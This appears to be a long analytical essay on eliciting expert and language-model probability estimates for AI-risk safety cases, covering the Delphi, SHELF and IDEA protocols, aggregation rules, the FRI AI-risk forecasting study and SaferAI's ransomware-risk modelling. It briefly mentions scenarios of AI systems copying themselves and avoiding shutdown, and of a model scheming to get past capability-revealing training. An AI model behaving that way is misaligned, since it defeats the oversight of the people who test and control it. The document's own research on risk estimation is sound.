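Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against his method, and he gives a persuasive example. Two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails, so they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed so that the method can be tested on it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast for the missing tail drops from 50% to 32%. If a head is removed instead, the forecast for that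 head drops by the same amount. Over ten tosses, the method appears to predict about 100 times worse than it really does. The example weights experts by likelihood, which simplifies the classical model, but the mechanism is the same.

A better reason for caution is that the winning score multiplies calibration by information, and performance weights win on information. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on unseen questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues regard this as a modest loss in exchange for much narrower intervals, and for many purposes it is. Someone writing a safety case may prefer the wider interval, since missing a severe outcome is usually worse than overstating the uncertainty. The comparison also tests each set of weights on only 20% of a study's seed questions, which is two questions in a study with ten.

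Researchers also disagree about whether skill persists. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that overconfidence varied less between experts than between questions, and concluded that screening experts with seed questions would probably achieve little. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If skill did not exist, scores in the shuffled panels should have varied as widely as in the real ones. They varied less, and the odds against this happening by chance were at least a million to one. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) also found stable individual differences, among both students and finance professionals. These findings are compatible, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions measure it noisily.

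Performance weights therefore have a moderate advantage, mostly in precision, which depends on having at least one good expert. The published evidence comes largely from Cooke and his collaborators, though they have released the data. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, performance weights did worse than equal weights on one study of surgical procedures, however they split the questions. A developer can run the same check on its own panel and use equal weights if performance weights do worse.

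### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Anyone who scores experts must still decide how the experts should talk to each other. Discussion lets them share evidence and notice that they have understood a question differently, but it also lets a senior or talkative member sway the others. The main protocols try in different ways to keep these benefits while preventing that influence.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and usually anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. Anonymity keeps them from deferring to rank, but they may still drift towards the majority, and agreement after three rounds may show only that people have stopped arguing. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied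 in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together. Each first writes down a private judgement, so that the first speaker cannot anchor the others. A facilitator then displays the individual distributions and leads a discussion of the reasons behind them. The group then agrees on one distribution, which need not be anyone's own opinion. It is meant to be what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, much like the hypothetical informed community in the earthquake studies. This avoids combining the judgements with a mechanical formula, but the result depends heavily on the facilitator. SHELF has also had much less testing against known answers than the classical model. And because the group produces only one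 final distribution, there are no revised individual answers to reweight later.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and answer privately, see one another's anonymised answers, and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so the result still includes dissenting views.

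IDEA also asks the expert for a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values, rather than for a 90% interval. If she says 10 to 30, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, the analyst can stretch the interval in proportion to get an 80% one, from about 7 to 33. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of this format in which 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. That is overconfident by 12 percentage points, compared with the 30 or more that are common when people are asked for an interval directly.

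Researchers tested the whole IDEA protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The combined group answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved both. Every group used IDEA, so the test does not show that IDEA works better than Delphi or SHELF.

### How the averaging rule changes the answer

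Delphi (if the rounds end without agreement), IDEA and the classical model all end by combining the experts' answers with a formula, and the choice of formula can matter more than the protocol. One of the most common formulas averages the experts' percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead spreads the probability over both experts' ranges, which at least shows the disagreement. In 18 of the 33 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged percentiles as miscalibrated.

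The same mistake affects best guesses. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians gave errors typically 46% larger than using the median of the equally weighted combination, and 65% larger than using the median of the performance-weighted one. (Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction.) Asking for full distributions is therefore worthwhile even when the decision-maker wants only one number.

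For the probability of a single event, the choice of rule can matter even more. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. The table shows four ways of combining these two figures, and what happens to the results if one of the figures changes.

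| Rule | 0.1% and 25% | 0.01% and 25% | 0.1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.57% | 3.1% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.6% | 0.50% | 2.2% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts back:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75}} \approx 0.0183 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.0183}{1.0183} \approx 0.018$$

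The simple mean is seven times as high. It is the right answer for a reader who thinks that one of the groups has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right. It barely changes if the sceptics say 0.01% instead of 0.1%, because the higher figure dominates. The geometric mean of odds behaves better when new evidence arrives. If everyone learns something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too, whereas the odds of the simple mean rise only by a factor of 2.3. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, which few people can judge, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

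Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence for working with odds. Moore and colleagues describe related research that averaged forecasts as log odds and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, on the grounds that each forecaster has only part of the available information. Applied to the FRI figures, doubling the log odds would turn 1.8% into 0.03%, a third of the sceptics' own figure. That justification does not fit this case, because doubling the log odds treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe, and the concerned group's 25% was a warning that the risk was high.

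None of these rules can be checked for events that have never happened. The mean also depends on how many people from each group were recruited to the panel. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, it would be 6.3%. A developer who reports only 1.8% or only 12.6% conceals the most important finding, that the groups' estimates differ by a factor of 250.

### Why the FRI groups disagreed

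FRI wanted to know whether the gap came from poor communication. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

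By the end, the two groups' medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

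The groups agreed on some points despite the gap between their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how likely AI systems were to develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

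This gap reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. No rule for averaging their forecasts can show which starting point is better. FRI chose its participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how opinion is distributed among experts in general.

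### The record on AI itself

Experts have also been wrong about how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, allowing AI tools on some tasks and forbidding them on others. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. A follow-up in 2026 with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

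The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do, but it is still useful evidence about judgement. The programmers were estimating the effect on work they had just done themselves, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. They never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Anyone who relies on staff impressions of how much a model speeds up research, as Anthropic has done in a survey, has the same problem.

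Forecasts of AI progress have tended instead to be too low. In 2026 FRI judged from recent benchmark scores that the median expert on its panel was considerably underestimating how fast AI was improving. Since the programmers overestimated how useful AI was and the forecasters underestimated its progress, a reader cannot correct AI experts' estimates by always moving them in the same direction. An expert who underestimates progress on benchmarks also may not underestimate harm, which depends on attackers, defences and much else.

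### Seed questions for rare AI harms

A developer could test its experts with seed questions before relying on them. Colson and Cooke say that these questions should come from the experts' own field and resemble the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions do not work because scores on them do not predict performance in the expert's field. Good sources of seed questions are unpublished data, forthcoming reports and new analyses of existing data.

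For cyber misuse, an analyst could ask experts how many of a fixed set of attack tasks a new model will solve in a test with unpublished results, how long human specialists took on those tasks, or how many ransomware incidents next quarter's official report will show. For a safeguard, the analyst could ask what share of a hired team's attacks will get through next month. In biology, experts could predict the results of an unpublished trial that measures how much a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task. The answers to all these questions will be known within months.

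Skill at such questions would probably transfer to similar inputs in a risk model, such as the success rate of a known type of attack against a slightly different safeguard. Transfer is more doubtful when the answer depends on what people choose to do. Colson and Cooke cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist at all for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, which is a serious worry for estimates of how many criminals will try to misuse a model. AI also changes quickly, so the questions that earned an expert her weight last year may no longer resemble the ones she is answering now.

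Seed questions are least useful for checking how well experts judge very small probabilities. The usual ones test whether 5% of the true values fall below the expert's lowest figure, and an expert can pass that test without being able to tell one chance in 1,000 from one in 100. Suppose she gives 0.1% to each of many independent events and none of them happens. By the 3/n rule, an analyst would need about 300 such questions to rule out a true chance of 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was no higher than 0.1%, whereas most panels answer ten to twenty seed questions.

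## Expert estimates of AI risk, from people and from language models

Cyberattacks are a reasonable place to start putting numbers on harm from AI because they happen often, specialists know their stages well, and people can at least try to count the money lost. SaferAI ran a small pilot on a single stage of an attack in March 2025, and in December 2025 it published estimates of the yearly damage from whole types of attack.

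### A pilot on one stage of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study based on a hypothetical attack by a criminal group on a large company. The researchers divided the attack into six parts and asked experts about one of them, whether the group manages to create and deploy malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how that figure would change if the group had a language model of a given ability, had bypassed the model's safeguards, and had completed the earlier parts of the attack.

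To describe the model's ability, the team used five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for these five ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve. They answered alone, compared answers, talked for five minutes and answered again, spending at most 15 minutes on each puzzle.

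Of the 20 people invited to join the panel, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The team then excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The published answers include estimates for the third puzzle from only five people.

With the models of the time, the experts put the group's chance of success at 30% to 35%. With a model that could solve the whole benchmark, they put it at 40% to 65%. Much of that range came from a split between the two discussion groups. They nearly agreed on the easiest puzzle, but on the second, one group averaged 41.5% and the other 27.7%. The group with the higher average reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real attacks are messier than tidy, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a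 model well.

The groups disagreed about what a puzzle score means, so more puzzle scores would not bring them to agree. Murray and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI.

The published answers also show how easily the estimates changed. On the first puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the five-minute discussion. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may have deferred to two colleagues, who had answered 25% and 25.5%. Those two both finished at 25.5%, half a point above the baseline they had been given, although nobody knows enough about criminals to be that precise. Some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. At least one resisted, going down from 45% to 40% on the third puzzle.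 It had taken human teams three times as long as the second, but this expert thought it more tedious than creative.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues turned the pilot into a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of attack. Risk here means the expected damage per year, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does.

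Murray and colleagues began by combining types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. With the help of four cybersecurity specialists, they cut these to nine, keeping mostly attacks that are common and realistic and where AI might help the attacker. This favours attacks that already happen, and they accept that the method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack.

Next, the team builds a model of each scenario. They split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could attract new criminals or make existing ones faster. They split the chance of success into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and keep only the stages that the attacker has to complete.

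The third step is to set a baseline, the value of every factor when attackers get no real help from AI. The team took these values from reports by police, government agencies and security companies, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and had a specialist review each model. To see whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they once planted three false probabilities among twelve, each with a false justification, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, with one reviewer and three errors, but it takes almost no effort and any developer could copy it.

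For the fourth step, the team looked at more than 20 benchmarks as possible indicators of a model's ability and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software weaknesses that companies had paid outsiders to find. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, although some of the nine scenarios depend on that.

Then the experts estimate how each factor changes as a model gets better at the benchmark. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part in two rounds of the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The questions resembled those of the pilot. Experts estimated what the value of a factor would be if a model could solve a given task and every easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. IDEA requires four numbers per answer, and the scenario had ten factors and five levels of ability, which makes 200 numbers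 per expert in each round. To save effort, the team did not ask about stages that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

In the last step, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It first fits a distribution to each expert's answer for each factor. In each repetition, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps each person's view of the problem intact, and the results show how far the experts disagree.

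### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8.1% | 1.62 |
| Damage per successful attack | \$200,000 | \$250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | \$20 million | \$68 million | 3.4 |

The attacker's chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of passing three stages. These are 50%, 40% and 25% without AI, and 60%, 45% and 30% with it. No factor in the table rises by more than 62%, but the expected damage more than triples. Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts have overstated each of the four AI figures by 20%, the total is about twice what it should be.

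The table multiplies best guesses, which the simulation avoids for good reason. An expert whose best guess is 130 groups might think 400 possible but fewer than 100 impossible. For quantities like this the team uses a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lower limit $a$, its most likely value $m$ and its upper limit $b$:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6} = \frac{100 + 4 \times 130 + 400}{6} = 170$$

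The mean is 31% above the best guess. If the number of attempts and the damage per attack are equally skewed, and the draws are independent, the expected damage is about \$153 million. Multiplying the best guesses gives less than half of that.

A single pessimist can also greatly raise the mean. If eight experts each expect damage of \$60 million and a ninth expects \$600 million, the panel's mean is \$120 million, twice what the other eight expect. One member of the Livermore earthquake panel had a similar effect on that panel's average.

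### What the nine experts estimated

The nine experts covered one scenario, in which an organised criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. SaferAI puts the cost at about \$10,000 and the time at eight weeks. The cost is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but the time is a bigger problem because a developer may want to release a new model before the experts have finished judging the last one. Recruitment is also a bigger problem than cost, since four in five of the specialists approached did not take part.

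The experts estimated that the expected damage would rise with the model's ability, and their uncertainty rose too. They had some evidence about what existing models could do for criminals, but had to imagine the effect of a model that solved every task. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities might differ less because none can exceed 1.

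The resulting distribution has a long tail of very high damage. Its mean lies above its 75th percentile, so at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes had less damage than the mean. If the distribution were lognormal, the mean would have to be at least about two and a half times the median. A decision-maker shown only the median would therefore see a much lower damage estimate than one shown only the mean.

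Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. An expert has some reason to do this if she knows that her colleagues reached a different answer from the same information. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's mean. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed and others hardly did. The correlation doesn't show who was right, because the whole group may be wrong, and a lone expert who knows something the others don't should be confident.

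Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of ability. The simulation weights all nine experts equally, so these answers affect the result as much as careful ones. If the team had first scored the experts on seed questions, it would have had a reason to keep or discount these answers.

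### What the estimates leave out

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They list many weaknesses, some of which would change the results considerably.

The simulation draws the number of attempted attacks and their success rate independently for each expert, though more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that succeeds more often. Suppose 2,000 and 6,000 attempts a year are equally likely, and so are success rates of 4% and 12%. If the two factors are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 320 a year. If high numbers of attempts always go with high success rates, it is 400. Drawing from one expert at a time captures part of this link, because an expert who is worried about one factor may be worried about the others too. But it does not capture a link that an individual expert believes in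 and has no way to report.

As with the seven-day claim, the estimate for each stage of an attack should assume success at all the earlier stages. The team asked the experts to assume success only at the previous stage, and argues that this is equivalent because the attacker needs every stage. But the two approaches can give different results. Suppose there are three stages, that the first and third succeed only against the half of companies with weak defences, and that the second succeeds half the time against anyone. The true chance of success is 25%, but an expert who considers only the previous stage will give 50% for each, and the product is 12.5%. They are equivalent if nobody can reach a stage without passing all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues say the order of the stages need not match that of a real attack. Experts who read the question as assuming success at every earlier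 stage would still give the right figures.

The risk models also hold defences fixed, although companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses. The team left this out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or two, but defenders would have had time to react before much more capable AI models arrive, so the estimates for those models are less believable. The estimates also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities. A developer with working safeguards could multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them, and SaferAI suggests adding this factor later.

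The experts probably gave too little weight to rare, extremely costly attacks, because they gave ranges for average values and few people can work out in their heads how much a one-in-1,000 event adds to an average. As a hypothetical example, if one successful attack in 1,000 caused \$1 billion of damage instead of the usual \$250,000, the average damage per successful attack would be five times as high. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

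Nobody has yet checked the estimates against real incidents. Murray and colleagues propose doing so by publishing predictions before an uplift study reports its results, or by looking for changes in security companies' records. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, certain ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise so much that companies tracking these groups should see it. The cause would still be hard to establish, because AI models and criminal habits both keep changing.

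The benchmarks are becoming outdated. A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of it, after which it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. SaferAI's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost every Cybench task it was given, with up to 30 attempts at each. This does not quite meet SaferAI's definition of saturation, which requires success more than nine times out of ten, but Cybench can measure little further improvement. For factors tied to Cybench, the column that SaferAI labelled as a hypothetical future now describes current models better than the "state of the art" column does. Any model that goes beyond the hardest task gets the same risk estimate, however much more it can do.

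SaferAI's method avoids the underestimation of AI progress that FRI saw in its expert panel in 2026, because SaferAI's experts only had to estimate what would follow if a model reached a given level, not when it would. Their answers stay usable when progress is faster than expected, at least until models reach the top of the benchmark.

### One question about total harm, or fifty small ones

Multiplying separate estimates may be unnecessary. One critic of SaferAI's approach has suggested describing the AI model to cybersecurity experts in as much detail as possible and asking them how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could then account for criminals crowding into profitable attacks, easy targets running out, and governments stepping in when losses become alarming. A product of separately judged factors omits these effects, any of which could matter more than the precise chance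 of passing one stage.

Murray and colleagues concede part of this. An expert who is asked whether a capable attacker will get into a system can draw on her knowledge of how often attackers succeed by any route. If the analyst asks about particular routes instead, her answers leave out any route the analyst forgot. Different experts may also picture different attacks when they answer the narrower questions, so the product of their answers may not describe any possible attack.

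SaferAI defends asking narrow questions partly on practical grounds. Experts told the team that narrow questions were easier to think about, and a broad question leaves even more room for people to imagine different things. The team also cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a problem down, though it admits that these may not apply to models like its own. Its better argument is that detailed estimates are easier to check. A reviewer can only accept or reject an expert's bare estimate of \$500 million in damage. If the expert also states how many groups, how many attempts and what success rate she assumed, a reviewer who knows that one of these is wrong can correct it and see how the total changes.

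SaferAI adds that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. This is a weak argument, because experts who agree about every factor and still disagree about the total must reject something in the model that connects the factors. An analyst who puts only the agreed answers into a model of their own choosing hides that disagreement.

Whether experts should estimate a risk directly or multiply estimates of its factors depends on the size of the errors. Suppose an expert's estimate of each of four factors is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of four. If they all lean the same way, it is off by a factor of 16. A direct estimate is better if its typical error is smaller than the product's, which may well be true for a familiar kind of loss. For an unfamiliar kind, an expert asked for a total may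 have nothing to base it on and may do her own rough multiplication without reporting it.

An analyst could test this by asking a panel about last year's losses from some type of fraud before the official figures come out. Half of the panel would estimate the total directly, and the other half would estimate the factors that multiply to give it. The official figures would be imperfect but accurate enough to reveal a tenfold error. Until someone runs such a test, a developer can ask every expert for both kinds of estimate. If an expert's factors multiply to \$68 million but her direct estimate is \$300 million, she should have to explain the difference, which may be due to something the model left out.

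### Simulated experts

SaferAI did not use a human panel for eight of its nine scenarios. Experts didn't have enough time to make the thousands of estimates these scenarios needed, so the team used a language model instead. Barrett and colleagues had tried something similar in early 2025 to find the probabilities that a safety case needs for its leaf claims and defeaters.

The simulated Delphi panel had 50 members. Each was an instance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the members' answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to members whose answers had changed least between rounds, though those members could still be wrong.

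Barrett and colleagues tested the simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. They consider the comparison unfair to the panel because the humans could follow the news until each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's training data ended.

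That is an impressive result for such a small model, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. A second forecaster says 95% for the 40 events that happen and 5% for the 60 that don't. She is slightly worse calibrated, because her 95% events happen every time, but her forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.0025. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did, and a forecaster with little information can be well calibrated by doing the same.

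A hundred questions is also a small sample for this purpose. If they were spread evenly over ten ranges of probability, each range would contain ten. Among ten events that each have a 50% chance, the share that happens typically differs from 50% by 16 percentage points through luck alone. And questions that resolve within months are more like seed questions than like the question of how likely a company is to ignore its own emergency plan.

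The panel's answers tended to be more scattered on the questions it got wrong, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for significance ($p = 0.053$). It deserves a larger test. If the pattern holds up, analysts could use disagreement between copies of a model as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable.

SaferAI simulated experts using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of the humans', its total is an eighth of theirs. In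 the full calculation, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

The close match on probabilities offers limited reassurance, because the people and the model both knew the values without AI and adjusted upward from them. The humans' answers may also be wrong. In an earlier comparison, SaferAI found that the model's estimates and reasons closely matched those of the more conservative of two groups of human experts. A developer who replaced a divided human panel with the model would get one side of the argument and might not notice that the other was missing.

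The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, while the model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The model sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although it was told that an AI able to do the harder task could also do the easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected the tasks' real difficulty better than their ranking did. Its estimates may also have depended on how relevant each task looked.

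This affected the results for the other scenarios. In two of the nine, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates imply that the AI of late 2025 would have reduced the damage. The model's written reasons were that AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also found a more mechanical cause, which was that the model tended to replace the baseline ranges, often very lopsided, with narrow, symmetrical ones.

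This can turn an increase into a decrease. Suppose the baseline for some factor has a lower limit of 10, a most likely value of 20 and an upper limit of 200. Its PERT mean is 48. The model then raises the most likely value to 25 but gives limits of 15 and 40, so the new mean is 26. The higher most likely value implies that AI makes things worse, but the mean has improved by nearly half. One cybersecurity expert reviewed the model's estimates for implausible values, but 25 would not look implausible. An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the most likely value and the mean have moved in the same direction.

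### Why repeatable answers can be wrong

Barrett and colleagues then asked their simulated panel about eight defeaters to the cyber safety case, running the process ten times for each. The standard deviation between runs was only four to seven percentage points. They see this as an advantage over human judgement, which can differ greatly between assessors. This consistency is useful to a reviewer, who can rerun the same instructions, change a word and see whether the answer changes.

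Repeating an estimate reduces its random error but not its bias. If the true chance that a defeater holds is 30% and the model's training leads it to estimate about 67%, its answers will stay near 67% however many times it is run. SaferAI checked that its model gave similar estimates of uplift from two different benchmarks, and they agreed within 3.6 percentage points, but this agreement doesn't rule out a bias that affects both estimates.

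The panel's answers give some reason to doubt that it judged each defeater on its merits. Seven of the eight averages fell between 62% and 73%, and most of the gaps between them are no larger than the variation from one run to another. Yet these seven defeaters include quite different worries, such as that developers have incentives not to shut a system down (67%) and that testers under pressure might choose biased tasks (66%). The eighth, that a model might scheme to get past the training meant to reveal its abilities, averaged 19%. The panel clearly distinguished that one from the rest, but for the other seven it may have been answering a vaguer question, such as whether a plausible worry is likely to be true.

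Fifty simulated experts are also much less than fifty experts. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If $n$ equally good judges have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho = 0$, fifty judges count as fifty. With $\rho = 0.2$ they count as fewer than five, and with $\rho = 0.5$ as about two. Adding judges hardly helps after that. A million of them at $\rho = 0.5$ would still count as two.

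Copies of one model were trained on the same data, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Telling one copy to answer as an economist and another as a security specialist changes what each focuses on but gives neither any knowledge the other lacks. SaferAI found that its five simulated specialists disagreed less than the human ones did. Barrett and colleagues set the model to vary its wording and answers widely, but this randomness spreads the answers around the model's usual estimate without moving their centre closer to the truth.

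Human experts are not independent either. They read the same reports and attend the same conferences, and nine experts with a correlation of 0.2 count as only three or four independent ones. But they have worked in different places and seen different attacks, so when one of them knows something the others don't, discussion can bring it out. Panel members who all know the same things have little to tell one another. SaferAI's simulated panel gained nothing from a second round, which the team notes is unusual for the Delphi method.

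A developer using simulated experts could reduce the shared error by mixing models from different companies, though these were trained on much of the same internet text. Giving some models confidential incident data that others lack would probably help more. The developer can also score the models on seed questions, as with human experts. Language models can answer hundreds of these questions, while people would tire, so the test would be far more precise than it is for a human panel. This works only if the answers became known after the models' training ended. Each new model would need its own test, because the scores of a small model from 2024 are weak evidence of how its successors would perform.

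## Testing how far the conclusion depends on each judgement

Nobody can check most of the numbers that people or language models judge for a safety case against outcomes. An analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to find out which numbers matter, by changing them and seeing how much the conclusion changes. If a judgement could be badly wrong without affecting the decision, it needs little further work.

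The seven-part fragment is small enough to show the main methods by hand. Its conclusion is that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The seven confidences are invented, and they multiply to 0.174.

### Changing one part at a time

The weakest part is the claim that monitoring detects an attack within a day, which has a confidence of 0.6. If the developer made that claim alone certain, confidence in the whole fragment would rise to 0.29. The next weakest is the side-claim that the shutdown drill resembled a real emergency, at 0.7, and making only that certain would give 0.25. Making both certain would give only 0.41. A developer who wants 95% has to improve all seven parts, because the product cannot exceed its lowest part and none of them is above 0.9.

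The same exercise is uninformative when the doubts are summed. Removing the largest doubt, 0.4, still leaves a total of 1.1, so the lower bound on confidence stays at 0. An analyst who looked only at this bound would conclude that no part matters.

Changing one input at a time also misses combined effects. Suppose harm occurs only if a monitor and its backup both fail. If both are working, breaking only one does not cause harm.

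### Dividing up the result

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary at once, each within its own range. For a result $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the two usual measures, called Sobol indices, are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. The first-order index, $S_i$, is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of $X_i$. The total index, $T_i$, is the share that would remain if they learned everything else. If the monitor and the backup each fail 10% of the time, independently, each has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. The gap shows that they matter mainly in combination.

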